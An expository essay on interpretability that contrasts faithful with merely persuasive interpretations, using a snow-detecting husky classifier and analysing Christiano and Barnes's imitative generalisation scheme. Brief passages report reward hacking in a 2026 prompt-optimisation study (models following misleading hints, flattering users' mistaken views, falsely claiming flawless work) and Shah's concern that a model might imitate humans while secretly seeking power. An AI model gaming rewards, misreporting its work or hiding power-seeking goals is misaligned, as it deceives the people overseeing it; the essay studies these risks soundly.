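# Criteria for telling faithful interpretations of neural networks from persuasive ones

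## Faithful, persuasive and useful interpretations

An interpretation of a neural network is a human-readable claim about what the network, or one of its parts, computes. Neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples. Engineers choose the architecture, but an automatic training procedure sets the millions of numbers that determine what the program does, so nobody writes down how it works. Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing description, and they need a way to tell an accurate description from one that merely sounds right. Over the past decade they have proposed several criteria. Some measure whether an interpretation is true of the network, others whether it helps people answer questions, and others whether people believe it.

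### Networks and claims about them

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, which is a number learned in training, and adds up the products. In a common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number it passes on for a given input is its activation, and a unit with a high activation "fires". In an image classifier, the bottom layer receives the pixels and the top layer has one unit for each possible answer.

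Intermediate units often respond to things people have words for. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes units for curves, floppy ears and dog heads. A circuit is a set of such units and the weights that connect them. In one circuit for dog heads, one pathway responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. In a later layer, a single unit responds to heads facing either way.

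Training needs examples that somebody has labelled with the correct answers. The procedure runs the network on an example, compares the output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer. A network can be perfect on its training data and still fail on new data that differ systematically from the old. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the records, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

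A fixed procedure can produce claims about single units. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of the 512 units in one late layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 1%. They compared these regions with the ones a separate vision model had marked for each of 1,825 concepts, and labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped best. When they switched units off, the four whose removal most impaired recognition of ski resorts were those labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. With all four off, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%).

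"This unit detects snow" is a claim about a definite object, and it can be false. Olah and colleagues want researchers to treat such claims as a biologist treats claims about an organism. In their view, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They also complain that the field's standards more often concern whether a method is useful than whether its statements are true.

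### Truth, conviction and use

The terms most in use come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Faithfulness, for them, is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to humans. Persuasiveness is a plainer word for plausibility. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats the two words as synonyms and adds that an explanation can have this property whether or not it is correct. (An explanation, here, is an interpretation of a single output.)

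"Reasoning process" is a loose phrase for the arithmetic a network performs. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, the same two researchers, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and recast it as an accurate attribution of causality to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a version that is easier to apply, in which a description of an internal state is faithful if the state plays the role in producing the output that the description attributes to it. In short, faithfulness is how accurately an interpretation describes what the network computes. Usefulness is how much an interpretation improves people's answers to some set of questions, so we have to specify the questions before we can measure it.

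Before this vocabulary existed, researchers already worried that they would end up rewarding persuasiveness. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, divided strategies for producing explanations into descriptive and persuasive ones. A descriptive strategy takes a format, such as a decision tree, and finds the explanation in that format that most closely matches the underlying model. A persuasive strategy allows a looser match to suit the reader. If the best-matching tree is 40 levels deep, too deep for anyone to follow, and a researcher removes everything below level 10, that cut is already a persuasive step in Herman's terms. Calling a step "persuasive" in this sense is not a criticism, and most readable accounts of a large network probably involve one.

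Herman worries about scoring explanations by how people react to them. People understand and trust a model better when it matches what they already expect. Where their expectations are wrong, such a score will at some point reward an explanation for resembling the mistake, even as the explanation becomes less faithful. Publication makes this worse because the strategies with the best scores get published and later researchers copy them, and nobody may know whether the scores came from accuracy or from matching how people tend to think. Gilpin and colleagues (2018) took up the warning in *Explaining Explanations* and stressed that human judges are strongly biased towards simple descriptions.

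One remedy Herman proposed is to work in two steps. Researchers would first produce the descriptive explanation, which they can score with a numerical measure of fit, without human judges, and only then adapt it to its readers. Herman made this argument in a position paper and did not test it experimentally, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites recent experiments in which people often found a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong.

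Jacovi and Goldberg go further and exclude human judgement from the measurement of faithfulness. They argue that a person who could tell whether an interpretation is faithful would already have to understand the model, and so would not need the interpretation. A human judge can report only how convincing it is. They also exclude checks against correct answers supplied by people, because an interpretation should cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and such answers reflect what people think the model should have done.

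The logical argument applies only to judging an interpretation by inspection. Someone who switches a unit off and watches the output change can see that a prediction failed without already understanding the network. The argument does rule out reading an interpretation, finding that it makes sense, and counting that as evidence.

Measuring how well people perform a task with an explanation does not show whether the explanation is faithful either, according to Jacovi and Goldberg. They illustrate this with a hypothetical system that processes a text and displays a heat-map of the words that supposedly mattered to its output. The heat-map highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation odd and distrust those outputs, so they make better decisions with the heat-map than without it, even though every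 heat-map misstates what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg more or less concede that nobody would build this system, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will raise users' scores in the same way.

Pinto and Paquette (2024), who work on models of student behaviour, don't separate usefulness from faithfulness so cleanly. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, they argue that an explanation must be at least minimally intelligible and faithful before it can be useful. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which question the explanation is meant to answer. The heat-map only helps someone decide whether to accept this output, as a warning light would. It wouldn't help an engineer work out which words to change in order to change the output. Lipton had already described a more respectable example,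 in which a diagnostic model can give a doctor useful evidence by pointing to similar past cases, without revealing anything about how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An interpretation is an approximation and loses information, so on some inputs it will not match the model's computation. Under a yes-or-no standard, a critic could declare any method unfaithful by finding one such input. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful an interpretation is for a particular model and task, or on a particular region of inputs.

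Olah and colleagues give a good example of the second kind of limit, a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. "This unit detects cats" describes it fairly well on photographs of animals but poorly on photographs of cars. Bau and colleagues also report a unit that its label fits imperfectly. Its best-matching concept is "airplane", but the overlap between the regions where it fires and the regions that show airplanes is only 9.0% of their combined area. Yet a simple threshold on the unit's activation distinguishes pictures of airplanes from other pictures with 85.6% accuracy.

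### The husky classifier

A made-up example shows how an interpretation can have some of these properties without the others. It adapts, with invented numbers, a dog-breed example that the AI researcher Beth Barnes used to illustrate imitative generalisation (a proposal to search for interpretations that people find likely and that lead them to correct answers). The training data are 1,000 photographs, of which 500 show huskies on snow and 500 show other dogs on grass. The new data are 200 photographs, of which 100 show huskies on grass and 100 show other dogs on snow. One unit in the network detects snow, and the network outputs "husky" when that unit fires and "other dog" when it does not. The network is therefore right on all 1,000 training photographs and wrong on all 200 new ones.

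Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately created a similar case. They trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of that shift may come from asking twice, but a true claim about the background evidently can convince people, at least those who have heard of this kind of problem.

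Interpretation A of the husky network's unit is "this unit fires on snow". Interpretation B is "this unit fires on huskies". Interpretation C is "this unit adds up 4,608 weighted numbers from the layer below and fires when the total exceeds 3.1", followed by the complete list of weights. Interpretation D is "this unit fires on dogs that face left".

| Interpretation | Faithful? | Convincing? |
|---|---|---|
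| A: "fires on snow" | Yes | Yes, for a reader who looks at the backgrounds |
| B: "fires on huskies" | No | Yes, and more readily than A for a reader who knows only the network's task and its training score |
| C: the sum, the threshold and the list of weights | Yes, completely | No, it persuades nobody of anything about what the unit detects |
| D: "fires on dogs that face left" | No | No, a glance at a dozen photographs disposes of it |

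*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) charts the outcome for the user under each combination of the same two properties. In the husky case, the harm comes from "fires on huskies". A reader who accepts that claim has a reason to rely on the network for exactly the photographs it gets wrong, whereas nobody will act on the claim about dogs that face left. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an interpretation, and takes the interpretation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful interpretation may therefore be the worst case.

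The list of weights shows that an interpretation can be faithful without being understandable. Gilpin and colleagues observe that one can always explain a network completely by printing all its operations and parameters. The difficulty is making an explanation both complete and understandable. An engineer could use the list in C to compute the unit's activation on any photograph, but a person reading it would learn nothing about snow.

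A reader might reject the interpretation "fires on snow" because snow is a poor basis for identifying a breed of dog. Pinto and Paquette note that an explanation that is faithful but clashes with intuition is evidence of a fault in the model. Here, the fault is the network's use of snow. A panel that graded interpretations by how sensible they sound would mark down the accurate one because it describes this fault, and would prefer the claim about huskies, which describes how the network's makers wanted it to work.

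On the training photographs, "fires on huskies" picks out the right unit, because the unit fires on every photograph with a husky and on no other. But as an account of what the unit does, it is not even roughly true. Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an internal state from describing it correctly, since a sentence can carry enough information to identify the state while misdescribing what it does.

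### What an interpretation can be checked against

Any check of an interpretation must compare it with the correct answer, the model's answer or the model's internal computation.

When people use an interpretation to label photographs of dogs, the correct answer is each dog's true breed, which training data already includes. However, the breed is a fact about the dog, and the network can misidentify it.

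The model's answer is whatever the network outputs, "husky" or "other dog", whether or not it is correct. Anyone who can run the network can collect any number of these answers without expert labels. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it helps people predict the model's answers to similar inputs. In the resulting test, an observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly altered question. In the husky case, the correct answer and the model's answer match on all 1,000 training photographs and differ on all 200 new ones, so a check that uses only the training photographs cannot show whether an observer is relying on knowledge of dogs or knowledge of the network.

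Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the internal computation between input and output matches too. An explanation is explanatorily faithful over a data distribution D to the extent that, for inputs in D, the activations s_i it implies at each layer i closely match the model's real activations x_i. The result depends heavily on the choice of D. If D contains only the husky training photographs, "fires on snow" and "fires on huskies" imply the same activation for the unit on every photograph, so even examining the unit directly would not distinguish them. That would require a photograph of another breed on snow, or of a husky on grass.

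In this field, faithfulness usually concerns a network's internal computation. Researchers can read all the activations and weights, but as *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) points out, real situations have no oracle that supplies the true explanation, so they rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, the conclusions from these proxies vary across tasks and models, and validating faithfulness is an open problem.

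Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the proxies then in use by the assumption behind each. Some tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Others assume that if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it reasons similarly about them. Tests of heat-maps assume that each part of an input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to later work to test whether these assumptions hold. The first assumption is easy to misapply in practice because nobody compares two models on every possible input. A second network that actually detected huskies would agree with the snow-detecting network on all 1,000 training photographs but disagree on all 200 new ones.

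## Agreement with training data as a test of an interpretation

Researchers can score an interpretation by giving it to people and checking how well they then reproduce the correct answers in the training data. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a score of this kind in 2020 as part of a scheme he called "learning the prior". Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, simplified the scheme and renamed it. Christiano and Barnes wanted to control how an AI system applies what it has learned from one body of data to another, so they needed a way to choose a text that people could rely on. They did not set out to grade interpretations of existing networks.

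### The problem of generalisation

Suppose we have a set D of questions with known answers and a set D′ of questions whose answers we want. In Christiano's example, D holds forecasts from the past few years and D′ holds questions about the coming years. The usual method is to fit a network to D and run it on D′. But many rules fit D equally well, and which one we get depends on details of the training, such as whether it favors small weights or rules that still work when parts of the network drop out at random. These details are in effect a prior, meaning a ranking of hypotheses by how likely they are before seeing any data. Christiano objects that this ranking looks nothing like the one a thoughtful person would start from.

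Barnes illustrates the complaint with dog breeds. If every husky in D stands on snow, two rules fit the data perfectly. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and the other is that a picture with many white pixels in its bottom half shows a husky. Nothing in the training steers a network towards the first rule, but people would dismiss the second on reading it, even if they had never seen a husky.

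If D were small, a person could read all of it, draw the lessons and answer the questions in D′. If D′ were too large for that person, people could answer a random sample of it, and a network trained to imitate their answers could answer the rest. People would then do all the generalising from D to D′, and the network would face only questions of the kind it had trained on, which Christiano thinks networks handle well.

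This plan fails when D contains billions of examples and a person has time to read only a few pages. Christiano's solution is to find a few pages, which he calls Z and Barnes calls z, that contain what a person would learn from D. People who have never seen D can then read z and answer the questions in D′ almost as if they had studied D.

### The objective

The scheme chooses the z that maximises

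log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every question x in D and its correct answer y. The human prior, prior(z), is the probability people give to z before they see how well it fits the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person gives to the answer y when looking at x and taking z to be true. The sum is the training-data agreement of z. People supply both terms, or models trained to imitate people do.

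The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of z after seeing D is proportional to prior(z) × P(D | z). If a person who accepts z would learn nothing about one answer from being told another, then P(D | z) is the product of the separate probabilities P(y | x, z), and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The text with the highest total, z*, is then the one that people would think most probable if they could take in all of D. People can judge each term by considering only z and at most one example, so nobody has to take in all of D.

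One reader of Barnes's proposal asked why she didn't just ask people what they conclude from the training data D, since z* seems to be what a person thinks the task is. She answered that the scheme is for cases where nobody can take in all of D. People supply the starting beliefs and judge single examples, and a computer updates those beliefs.

We can work out the sum for the snow-detecting husky network described earlier. Take interpretation B, "this unit fires on huskies", as z. A reader who doesn't know the breeds looks at each of the 1,000 training photographs, sees whether the unit fires, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 each time. The training-data agreement is

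1,000 × ln 0.99 = −10.05

The highest possible value is 0, for a reader who is certain and right on every photograph. A reader with no interpretation, who gives each label a probability of 0.5, gets 1,000 × ln 0.5 = −693.1, and a reader given "this unit fires on dogs that face left" would score about the same. Confident mistakes lower the sum sharply. If the reader of B gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01 on ten of the photographs, the sum would fall from −10.05 to −56.0.

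B is false, yet its sum is close to the maximum. An equally confident reader gets exactly the same sum from the true interpretation, "this unit fires on snow". The sum does not compare z with what the unit does, so agreement with the training data measures only how useful z is for naming the breeds in D.

The two terms also differ in size. An interpretation that people consider a one-in-a-million possibility has a log prior of −13.8, while the difference between B and blind guessing is 683. With 1,000 examples, then, the human prior can hardly make up for a bad fit, and it matters mostly when interpretations fit about equally well.

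### From people's judgements to a trained model

A search might go through millions of candidates for z, far more than people could score. Barnes therefore trains models to do the scoring instead, in four steps.

1. People rate how plausible they find various candidates for z, and one model learns to predict the ratings. People also look at a question from D, a candidate z and an answer, and rate how plausible the answer is if z is true. A second model learns to predict those ratings.
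2. A computer searches for the z with the highest total, using the two models in place of people.
3. While the search is running, people keep rating the kinds of z that it has reached, and both models retrain on the new ratings. Without this, the search could end up among texts unlike any that people had rated, where the models' predictions might be worthless.
4. People take z* and use it to answer a sample of the questions in D′. A third model learns to predict their answers, and then answers the rest of D′.

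In the text version of Barnes's dog example, z is a set of instructions that describes each breed in a sentence or two. At the fourth step, a worker sees a photograph of a husky on grass, reads that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and estimates how likely it is that the photograph shows a husky. The worker looks at the dog because the instructions describe dogs. If the third model imitates such workers accurately, it will label huskies on grass correctly, even though D contains no examples of them.

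Barnes admits that it would be unreasonable to ask people for the probability of a page of text. She would instead have them say which of two candidates is more likely, or compare two examples under the same z. She would then fit numerical scores to the comparisons. She also admits that the scheme is unnecessary for classifying dog breeds, because workers could use an existing guide or look through D and make their own notes. It is meant for tasks where the link between the data and the labels is too complicated for people to pick up that way.

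The stand-in models are large networks, and one commenter worried that they might learn the facts in D directly, so that z could stay empty. Christiano replied that the model estimating P(y | x, z) would gain nothing by this, because it is trained to match what people say after reading z, not the correct labels. People who have read an empty z cannot tell which dog is the husky, so a model that imitates them accurately will also give each label a probability of about 0.5. Information about D can raise the score only if it is written into z, where people can read it.

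Another commenter asked whether the third model brings back the original problem, since it is also a network with a strange prior. Christiano replied that it trains on a random sample of the questions it will later answer, so it never has to generalise to a new kind of question. This protects only the average quality of the answers. If people answer N questions and the model then answers 10N more, it could give a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10N and probably get through training unnoticed. Christiano accepted this and said that rare failures need a separate remedy.

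### A sign error in the Bayesian version

Christiano doesn't want z to be a single confident story. He wants it to express uncertainty, for example by stating that the reproduction number of a disease lies somewhere between 2 and 3. A text like that assigns a probability z(h) to each of many hypotheses h, and "how likely is z?" is no longer quite the right thing to ask. The appendix to Barnes's post replaces the log prior with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

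KL(z ‖ prior) = Σ z(h) log [z(h) / prior(h)]

with the sum over all hypotheses. It is zero when z equals the prior and grows as z moves away from it.

This term needs a minus sign, but Barnes prints it with a plus and states that maximising the total gives exactly the correct Bayesian update. With a plus, z would earn points for departing from what people believed beforehand. For example, when z puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, the divergence is −log prior(h), so a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01 gains 4.6 points when it should lose 4.6. With a minus sign, the term becomes log prior(h), which agrees with the simpler formula in the main part of her post, so the error does not affect the proposal itself.

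Even with the right sign, the match with Bayes' rule is exact only if the second term averages log P(y | x, h) over the hypotheses, weighted by z(h). A person who reads an uncertain z will instead report a single probability that is already averaged over the hypotheses, and the logarithm of that average generally differs from the average of the logarithms.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), an exposition of the scheme, interprets Christiano's and Barnes's descriptions differently from how they intended. Every concrete version of the procedure amounts to picking the single most probable z, as in the formula without the divergence.

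### Explanations that "sound fishy"

A much simpler method seems to get the same result. In a comment on Barnes's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a system that learns to predict the future and explain its reasoning. Training would reward correct predictions and penalise explanations that "sound fishy". He asked whether this differed in any important way from imitative generalisation.

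Barnes replied that nothing in Ngo's version makes the explanation match the system's reasoning, so it might not help anyone predict how the system will behave on new data. In her scheme, the quality of z depends on how well people predict when they use it.

On the husky photographs, a system trained in Ngo's way could label the photographs by the snow in them and explain each label by saying that the animal is large, fluffy and wolf-like. It would receive the full reward, because all 1,000 labels would be correct and no explanation would sound fishy. It would then mislabel all 200 new photographs. The penalty depends only on how persuasive the explanations are, and the explanations play no part in producing the labels.

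In imitative generalisation with written instructions, people choose the labels by following the text. If the text told them to look for snow, they would make the same mistakes on the new photographs, but anyone who read the text beforehand could see why. A text that sounded sensible but gave no guidance would score about as badly as guessing.

With written instructions, Barnes's scheme therefore guarantees a kind of faithfulness. The text describes how people produce the answers, because they produce them by following it. This faithfulness doesn't extend to any other system. If somebody else trained an ordinary network on D, excellent instructions for recognising huskies would reveal nothing about how that network recognises them.

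### A network with annotations

Barnes lists several practical drawbacks of written instructions. A text that held everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. Searching over texts is hard because there is no gradient, which ordinary training uses to determine which way to adjust each weight. Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words efficiently. Pictures could help with instructions about dogs, since people are good at recognizing dogs by sight, but Barnes finds it much less clear how to help a person follow instructions about protein folding.

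She hopes that debate will help with the length of the text. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. The systems could cite the few relevant passages of a z that nobody has read in full. Her interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP also covers how imitative generalisation could augment debate.

Her other option is to let z be a neural network with annotations describing what its parts do. For example, neuron 327 might be annotated as indicating dog ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. The search adjusts weights and annotations together to find a combination that people consider likely and that leads them to the right labels when they run the network and read the annotations. It can start from a network already trained on D, since that network will contain features relevant to dogs.

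This means people don't have to understand every step. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label the photographs. Using only text, that person would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel. But if they had a network whose annotated circuits detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats, they could check which circuits are active and reason from those features.

In this version, z contains interpretations in the full sense, because "neuron 327 indicates dog ears" is a claim about part of a network and can be false. Barnes's answer to Ngo is also weaker, because a person can get the right label from the final neuron regardless of the other annotations, so good labels no longer show that people relied on those annotations. Barnes relies on the human prior to rule out annotations that don't fit the weights.

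The annotated network makes the scheme similar to microscope AI, an idea from Chris Olah that Evan Hubinger wrote up. As Barnes paraphrases it, researchers train a network, study what it has learned with interpretability tools, and use that knowledge to help people do the task themselves, without ever using the network directly. This is attractive for safety because nobody has to deploy anything resembling an agent, and because people can inspect each piece of knowledge before relying on it. They would therefore not unknowingly use a concept that generalises badly or a part of the network that pursues an objective of its own.

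Microscope AI starts with an ordinary network and extracts something readable from it, whereas imitative generalisation searches among readable objects from the start. Both require a readable object that holds everything the network has learned. Barnes's example of what one might look like is the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the significant neurons and layers in several vision networks. She reports that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from playing with it. This is some evidence that the visualisations are useful, but it doesn't show how much of the networks' knowledge they convey.

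Christiano first imagined z as an enormous text that another model would produce piece by piece on request. He later wrote that z will probably have to reflect the structure of an ordinarily trained network, because it has to compete with everything that network's weights contain. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that imitative generalisation might then become a version of microscope AI. In that case, searching for a good z would largely mean searching for a good interpretation of a trained network, and agreement with the training data would be one of the two criteria for choosing an interpretation.

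### Experiments close to the proposal

Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. There are experiments on parts of the idea, however.

Three years before Barnes's post, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) estimated a prior over models from user studies in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*. They looked for the model M that maximises p(X | M) × p(M), where X is the data. The formula has the same form as Christiano's, but its terms mean different things. Here M is the predictive model itself, usually a decision tree. p(X | M) depends on the model's accuracy, which a computer can calculate without human input. p(M) measures how quickly people can work out what the model will predict, which is a version of simulatability. Participants saw a tree and the features of one case and had to identify the tree's prediction. The shorter their average response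 time, the higher the tree's prior.

Measuring each value of this prior requires a user study, so Lage and colleagues first built a pool of accurate models. They trained 500 decision trees on each of three datasets, one artificial, one about whether mushrooms are poisonous and one about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For a fourth dataset, on types of forest cover, they trained 250 neural networks. They then used a statistical model, based on the response times collected so far, to choose which model to show people next.

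They first ran simulations without participants, to see what happens when researchers optimise the wrong measure of readability. They used four computable measures of a tree, including the number of nodes and the average path length. One measure stood in for people's real preference while the search optimised another. The model that was best on one measure could rank far down on another. Estimating the right measure from a small sample of cases could work better than calculating a wrong one precisely. This is a reason to prefer small user studies to exact formulas that nobody has checked against users.

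The participants in the human experiment were graduate students and postdocs in machine learning, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions on each of ten successive trees. Response times fell as the search went on. Practice seems to account for little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The search arrived at trees with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and at a tree with few features for the census data, so what makes a tree easy to use may depend on the task.

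The differences were not statistically significant with so few participants. An earlier pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had more participants but noisier results. They averaged 30.9 seconds on the tree with longer paths and 31.6 seconds on the other. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full experiment on Mechanical Turk would cost about $1,000. They tested the neural networks only in simulation.

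The study makes it plausible that a search can use human responses as a prior, but it does not establish whether a human prior leads to true interpretations. A decision tree is already a complete description of how it reaches its predictions, and the participants were not asked whether they believed anything. Christiano's prior is a judgement of how likely z is to be true, and people may be able to use a claim quickly even if it is wrong.

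More recently, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and colleagues, 2026) tested the other half of the idea, a search for readable text that improves performance. It compared two ways of making a language model earn more reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In prompt optimisation, another language model proposes revisions to the model's written instructions while the weights stay fixed, so whatever is learned has to go into the instructions.

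Three experimental settings each had a deliberate flaw in the reward. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint. In the second, it earned reward for agreeing with the mistaken ideas of users who had trusted AI advice before. In the third, it made chains of linked words and could earn reward by insisting that its work had no faults. When optimised instructions often led the model to exploit the flaw, the instructions described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. The exploit appeared less consistently in the written reasoning of models that had learned similar behaviour through reinforcement learning.

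A commenter saw big similarities between this work and imitative generalisation, and knew of no experiments on the latter. The instructions do resemble z in imitative generalisation, since their score depends on how well a reader performs with them. But the reader is a language model, and the search doesn't involve a human judging whether the instructions are likely to be true.

The results support Barnes's worry about putting knowledge into words. In two of the three settings, no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, and Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to express in language. Readable text also didn't always have the effect its wording suggested. When a language model deleted the passages that described an exploit, it sometimes left harmless-looking phrases that still led to the exploit, though less often than before.

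## How a false interpretation can pass the training-data test

People can use an annotated network to label data correctly even when the annotations are wrong. Barnes gives the simplest case in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. If someone annotated a snow-detecting circuit as a husky detector, people would label the training photographs just as well. She raises this as a difficulty for imitative generalisation, but it is also a reason not to treat agreement with the training data as evidence that an interpretation is true.

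### The argument

In the husky network, one unit fires on snow, and the network outputs "husky" whenever that unit fires. Interpretation A is the true claim, "this unit fires on snow", and interpretation B is the false one, "this unit fires on huskies".

1. An interpretation's training-data agreement depends only on the probabilities that its readers give to the correct labels.
2. In the 1,000 training photographs, every husky stands on snow and every other dog stands on grass. The unit therefore fires on the 500 photographs of huskies and on no others.
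3. Someone who answers "husky" whenever the unit fires will give the same answers after reading A as after reading B. If this person gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, both interpretations score −10.05.
4. A and B cannot both be true. A snow detector will not fire on a husky standing on grass, and a husky detector will.
5. A true interpretation and a false one can therefore have the same score, and the score cannot show which is which.

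Suppose an engineer now replaces the network with another whose unit does detect huskies. The new unit fires on the same 500 training photographs, so readers give the same answers as before. Both scores stay at −10.05, even though B is now true and A is now false.

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. When several theories fit all the observations, we cannot choose between them from the observations alone. Any property that the 500 husky photographs share and the other 500 lack will give another interpretation with the same score, such as "this unit fires on pictures with a white lower half". The husky case is mild because a single photograph of a husky on grass, which the training data don't include, would show which claim about the unit is wrong.

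### When the true interpretation scores lower

A tie is actually the better outcome for A. Someone who learns that a unit fires on snow may well doubt that it is a good guide to breed, since other dogs also go out in the snow. Suppose this doubt leads the reader of A to give each correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.99. A's score is then

1,000 × ln 0.9 = −105.4

while B's is still −10.05. In Bayesian terms, a gap of 95.3 means that the labels favour B by a factor of about 10^41. The true interpretation loses heavily because it made its reader cautious.

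The caution is justified because the unit indicates the wrong answer on all 200 new photographs, which show huskies on grass and other dogs on snow. A reader of B who still trusts the unit gives each correct label a probability of 0.01 and scores −921.0. The doubtful reader of A gives each correct label 0.1 and scores −460.5. Guessing would have scored −138.6, better than either reader. Doubt lowered the score by 95.3 on the training photographs but raises it by 460.5 on the new ones.

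A would avoid the penalty if z also included the fact that all the huskies in these photographs stand on snow. Christiano's readers consider only one photograph at a time, so without that fact they have to rely on their own beliefs about how often huskies stand on snow. With it, the reader of A could be as confident as the reader of B, and A's score would return to −10.05. But the added fact describes the photographs and adds nothing about the unit, so an interpretation can gain points from information that has nothing to do with the network.

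### True facts about dogs

By extension, z can also pass the test by stating a fact about dogs instead of describing the network. For example, z might consist only of the true sentence that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. A reader who looks at the animals and gives each correct label a probability of 0.99 scores −10.05, the same as the readers who followed the unit.

The sentence becomes a false interpretation when somebody presents it as an account of what the network computes. Someone who followed it would label nearly every dog in the 200 new photographs correctly, but the network mislabels all of them. Anyone who used the sentence to predict the network's outputs would be wrong all 200 times.

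An annotation can also mix the two kinds of claim. Suppose someone annotates the snow unit with "indicates a husky, which is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". People could label the photographs correctly by looking at the dogs and ignoring the unit, and the whole annotation would get the credit, including its false claim about the unit.

Ngo noted this possibility in a comment on Barnes's post. As far as he could see, only the human prior stops z from consisting mainly of knowledge about the world. But the prior does not rule out plain facts about dogs, because people rightly find such sentences likely.

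### Whether correct answers are enough

A defender of imitative generalisation can accept all of this and argue that it is not a defect. Christiano and Barnes want correct answers to new questions, so a field guide to dogs does not need to describe neural networks. The scheme succeeds if workers who follow the guide label huskies on grass correctly.

The reply works for written instructions, because people follow the text itself, which doesn't need to describe any other system. It fails when the answers come from running a network. In Barnes's annotated version, people run the network on the new photographs and use the annotations to interpret its activations. If they believe B, they will mislabel all 200.

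Someone who wants to repair the network also needs a true interpretation. An engineer who believed A would know to collect photographs of huskies on grass and retrain the network, but one who believed B would have no reason to suspect the backgrounds.

The need is greatest in the cases the scheme is meant for. Barnes wants the people who supervise a powerful model to have access to everything it knows, because otherwise it could propose plans that look good to them but have serious consequences they cannot foresee. A z with many correct facts could still omit the knowledge that matters for such a plan, and its score on questions people can already answer would not reveal the omission.

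Underdetermination also arises at the last step of the scheme, where a model learns to imitate the people who use z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that this model might have the goal of gaining power and answer as people would only as a means to that goal. During training, its answers would match those of a model with no such goal. A good z improves the answers being imitated, but we can't tell from it why the model gives them.

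### Held-out and deliberately varied photographs

Machine learning researchers usually guard against misleading training scores by holding data back. They might search for z using 800 of the photographs, chosen at random, and then score it on the other 200. This catches a z that has memorised accidental details, such as "the picture with the red sledge shows a husky", because the sledge will not appear in the other 200.

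The training-data test doesn't distinguish A from B. Every husky in a random sample of the training photographs stands on snow, so equally confident readers of A and B both score −2.01 on the 200 sampled photographs. They would still tie on a million more photographs from the same source.

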